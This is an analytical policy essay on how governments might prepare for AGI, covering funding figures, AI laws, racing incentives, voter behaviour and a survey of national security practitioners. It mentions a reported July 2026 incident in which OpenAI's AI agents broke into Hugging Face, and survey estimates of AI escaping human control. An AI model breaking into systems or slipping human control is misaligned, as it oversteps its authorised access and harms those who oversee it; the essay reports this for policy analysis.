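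Slowing AI development to make up for a late start delays AI's benefits and requires rivals to slow down too, whereas starting the laboratories two years earlier would have cost only two more years of upkeep. There may be other good reasons to slow down, such as giving researchers time to make AI safer, but a government that prepares early has less need to ask for more time.

### If AGI is very near

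Some company leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if these forecasts are right, and they see this as an argument for urgency. That argument holds for measures that work quickly, but a four-year project can't prevent a disaster that happens in two years, even if the government starts it immediately.

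The choice between quick and slow projects depends on how likely AGI is to arrive very early. Suppose two projects cost the same. One is ready almost immediately and averts 10% of the loss. The other takes four years and averts 30% if it is ready before AGI arrives, but nothing otherwise. If AGI does arrive, let *p* be the chance that it comes within those four years. The slow project then averts 30% × (1 − *p*) of the loss on average, so the quick one is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

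Most of the forecasts put *p* well below two-thirds. The AI safety leaders' answers in February 2026 imply about a quarter, and the answers of LEAP's experts imply much less. Lifland and colleagues might go above two-thirds, since they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Under almost all the other forecasts, the chance of a very early arrival is a reason to add quick measures while keeping the slow ones.

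Slow projects can also be worth finishing late. Income support that begins two years after mass layoffs still helps people who haven't found work, but a laboratory that opens after a catastrophic release can't undo the release.

Within months, a government could negotiate access to unreleased models, let more of its staff use the best AI, and write and rehearse an emergency plan. These steps would still be useful if AGI took decades, so a government doesn't have to believe the shortest forecasts to take them.

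## Why preparation may fall short even when the argument is accepted

Officials, voters and company leaders could accept the case for preparing early and still prepare too little, because the people who would have to pay for it often get few of the benefits. These same groups can also overreact, especially after a frightening incident.

### How much preparation exists

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grant-makers, gives rough figures that add up to about $550 million in philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety was only about $9 million in 2017.

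The 2026 total could be quite inaccurate. The figure for Longview Philanthropy, a large donor, is based on the assumption that it will direct as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on its plan to give away $1 billion across all causes, and its work on "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another.

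The bulletin leaves out government spending and the safety teams inside AI companies, which could be large. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee puts the 2024 budget of the US government's AI Safety Institute at about $10 million.

Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. That is about $400 for every dollar of philanthropic funding for AI safety. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $725 billion pays for buildings and equipment, not all of it for AI, and safety researchers use some of the same computers.

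### What laws and voluntary agreements require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general-purpose models they offer. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and order them to withdraw models.

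In the United States, Illinois and New York have passed laws regulating the most advanced AI models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

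Federal policy on military AI has mostly aimed at faster adoption. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum in which the president told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and bring in leading AI models sooner. In July, a Senate committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would still need to pass Congress.

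Most of these measures put duties on developers. A government that receives their safety plans and incident reports still needs its own experts to check them.

### Why the spending gap doesn't prove underinvestment

The gap between spending on safety and spending on AI doesn't show that safety spending is too low. A smoke alarm costs a tiny fraction of what a house costs, but that doesn't mean the owner has spent too little on alarms.

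Lee makes a similar comparison with military spending, arguing that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) than on its military must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. Readers replied that the right ratio of spending needn't match the ratio of the risks, because it also depends on how far extra spending would reduce each risk. If the same amount of money could cut either a risk with an expected loss of 100 by 1% or a risk with an expected loss of 500 by 0.1%, the government should spend it on the smaller risk, because that prevents an expected loss of 1 rather than 0.5.

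Lee answers that nobody can be sure safety spending is ineffective. If there is a 50% chance that it works as well as military spending, its expected effect is at least half as large, so doubt about whether it works can't justify spending 8,000 times more on the military. That is a good reply to someone who would spend almost nothing on safety, but the 50% is a guess. One reader also objected that budgets need concrete plans, and that Lee hadn't said what the money would buy.

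The spending gap is therefore limited evidence of underinvestment. A better reason to suspect it is that the people who decide how much to spend have weak incentives to spend enough.

### Benefits that go to other people

Suppose a safety test costs a developer 10 and prevents an expected harm of 100, but only 5 of that harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. Society as a whole gains 90 from the test, but the developer loses 5 by running it. If courts made developers pay for more than a tenth of the harm they cause, running the test would save the developer money. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

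Governments have a weaker version of the same problem. If the US government counts only its own citizens, it ignores most of the lives its spending might save. Each government can also hope that another will pay. Shulman and Thornley's calculation suggests that the benefits to Americans alone could justify some spending, but a government that spends only that much will still do less than would be best for the world.

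Companies have similar reasons to keep warnings to themselves. Sarma and colleagues want the leading developers to track how much of their AI research is done by AI, since this would be an early sign of very rapid progress. Everyone would benefit from the warning, but a company that shares such figures on its own may help its competitors or attract regulation. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest industry-wide commitments, or agreements that governments help arrange.

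### Why each developer keeps racing

Jones, the economist who estimated how much to spend on AI safety, told Gilson (2026) that AI developers face a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Jones gave no payoffs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Two companies compete for a market worth 100. They get 50 each if both race or both slow down, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that races also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers each company's expected payoff by 20.

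| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A races | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows down, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and also races, so they get 10 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had slowed down.

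A fee of more than 10 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both. Jones suggests a tax on the chips used for AI, which could also fund safety research. The tax would discourage racing only to the extent that racing takes more chips than slowing down, and careful companies would pay it too. He also suggests international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, though he thinks AI may be harder to contain.

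The dilemma disappears if racing is dangerous enough to the companies themselves. If each company that raced lowered both companies' payoffs by more than 30 instead of 20, each would do better by slowing down whatever the other did. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore lead developers to slow down without an agreement, and may help explain why some of them paused work in 2026. Real developers also deal with each other year after year, so they can reward a rival's restraint or respond when a rival breaks a promise.

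A developer may also keep racing because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Jones says this belief is part of each company's reasoning. Every company can sincerely believe this, even though they can't all be more careful than their rivals.

Governments can reason in the same way. According to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is the argument for preparing turned around, with slow adoption as the worse mistake. The United States could suffer both from adopting military AI too slowly and from testing it too little, so an official can accept that one mistake is worse than the other without knowing which one to worry about.

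### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters. They compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They followed each county over time and allowed for national swings to see whether the president's party did better where spending had risen.

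Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Each extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

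Healy and Malhotra also estimated that raising preparedness by 1% over two election cycles cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage in that cycle, and about $15 when they included later years. These are averages for past projects, so the next dollar would prevent less damage if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

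Voters failed to reward even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so a slow payoff doesn't seem to be the only reason they ignore preparedness. The type of spending mattered more. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. If voters treat AI the same way, a politician would gain more from income support for displaced workers than from a laboratory that tests models.

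Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less disaster relief. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who spent on prevention over those who spent on relief. Actual ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

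Both findings could be right, because people can't reward prevention they haven't heard about. Disasters are already in the news when relief arrives, but few people notice a new flood wall. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention, which would give them little reason to publicise it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that linked opposition to a lack of information about the benefits, rather than a lack of experience with disasters.

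If poor publicity is the main problem, politicians could win support for AI preparation by explaining it better. But public support for flood defences may not extend to AI preparation, because Americans know what floods and fires do and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

### Why success is hard to see

People can see what relief does for them after a disaster, but to judge preparedness, they have to imagine how much worse the disaster would have been without it, or imagine a disaster that it prevented.

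Even a very effective safeguard can leave little evidence that it works. Suppose it halves the yearly chance of a serious AI accident, from 4% to 2%. The chance of ten years without an accident then rises from 66% to 82%. A decade without one is therefore only weak evidence for the safeguard, since that was the likely outcome anyway. Critics can call the safeguard an unnecessary cost each year that no accident happens, and say it failed if one does.

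Testing laboratories are easier to justify if they find faults that a developer then fixes, because officials can show people the faults. But a laboratory may have to keep the most serious faults secret so that attackers can't use them.

### Forecasts that don't help officials choose

Officials may also ignore a forecast because it doesn't help them choose between policies. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a 20% chance of some event. An official who hears this figure still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

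LEAP's forecasts imply about a 31% chance that AI will cause a major accident or attack by 2035, but they don't estimate how much a particular policy would change that chance. Suppose the panel had instead given a 31% chance under present policy and a 25% chance if the government built a network of testing laboratories. If such an event would cost $100 billion, the network would be worth about $6 billion, which an official could compare with its price.

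Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters for such conditional estimates. These would be more useful but harder to check, because the government will either build the network or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. They also wouldn't make officials agree, since officials could accept the same numbers and still differ about how much risk to take. Sarma and colleagues add that agencies rarely start using forecasts in planning unless senior officials direct them to.

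### How national security practitioners see the risk

Many people who work on US national security already take the danger seriously. Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032.

The 111 respondents are not a representative sample. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and those who replied were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

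The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release about the survey, incorrectly reports this figure as the share of respondents who expected it to happen. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

Respondents thought a catastrophe was much less likely than a loss of control. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Many respondents must think that people could lose control of an AI system without mass deaths, or must have had fairly minor losses of control in mind.

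Only 56 people in the survey gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they thought society should accept. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and another 16% put both in the same range. So although 61% put the risk at or above their limit, fewer than half clearly said it was too high.

Respondents were more worried about the government's ability to respond than about a lack of technology. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Respondents also wrote that the government has too few technical experts, can't test AI systems independently, and has no agreed way to act on a warning sign.

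About three-quarters of these practitioners rated model testing as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, so many of them favour a measure they think their government can't carry out properly. They were more divided on how fast to develop AI, with 38% wanting a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. People can therefore agree that the government should test AI models without agreeing on whether to slow AI down.

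### Pressure to overreact

Voters and officials who overlook a danger for years may react strongly once it makes the news. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within two weeks, campaigners asked for a federal investigation, members of Congress requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. These were modest steps, but a deadly incident would put officials under pressure to act more drastically before they understood what had happened.

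A vivid event can also draw money away from preparing for other dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government greatly increased grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Healy and Malhotra found that other spending on disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, though the cuts may not have made the damage worse. A major cyberattack by AI agents could similarly lead a government to neglect engineered pandemics.

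Organisations that work on AI risk have an incentive to make it look large. If the danger seems to be growing, a testing agency can ask for a bigger budget and a safety charity can raise more money. This is a reason to check their evidence, especially when they propose a programme they would run themselves. It doesn't make their warnings wrong, just as a company's interest in selling AI doesn't prove that its products are dangerous.

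Large AI companies may also welcome rules that cost smaller rivals more to follow. Several practitioners in the survey worried that officials without technical knowledge rely too much on what companies tell them. Cybersecurity Dive links this reliance to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. A company could use that influence to block rules it dislikes or promote rules that favour it.

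These pressures don't cancel out the reasons for doing too little, because they affect different measures. After an incident, a government could rush through a strict licensing law with help from the largest companies and still have no staff who can test the models it licenses.
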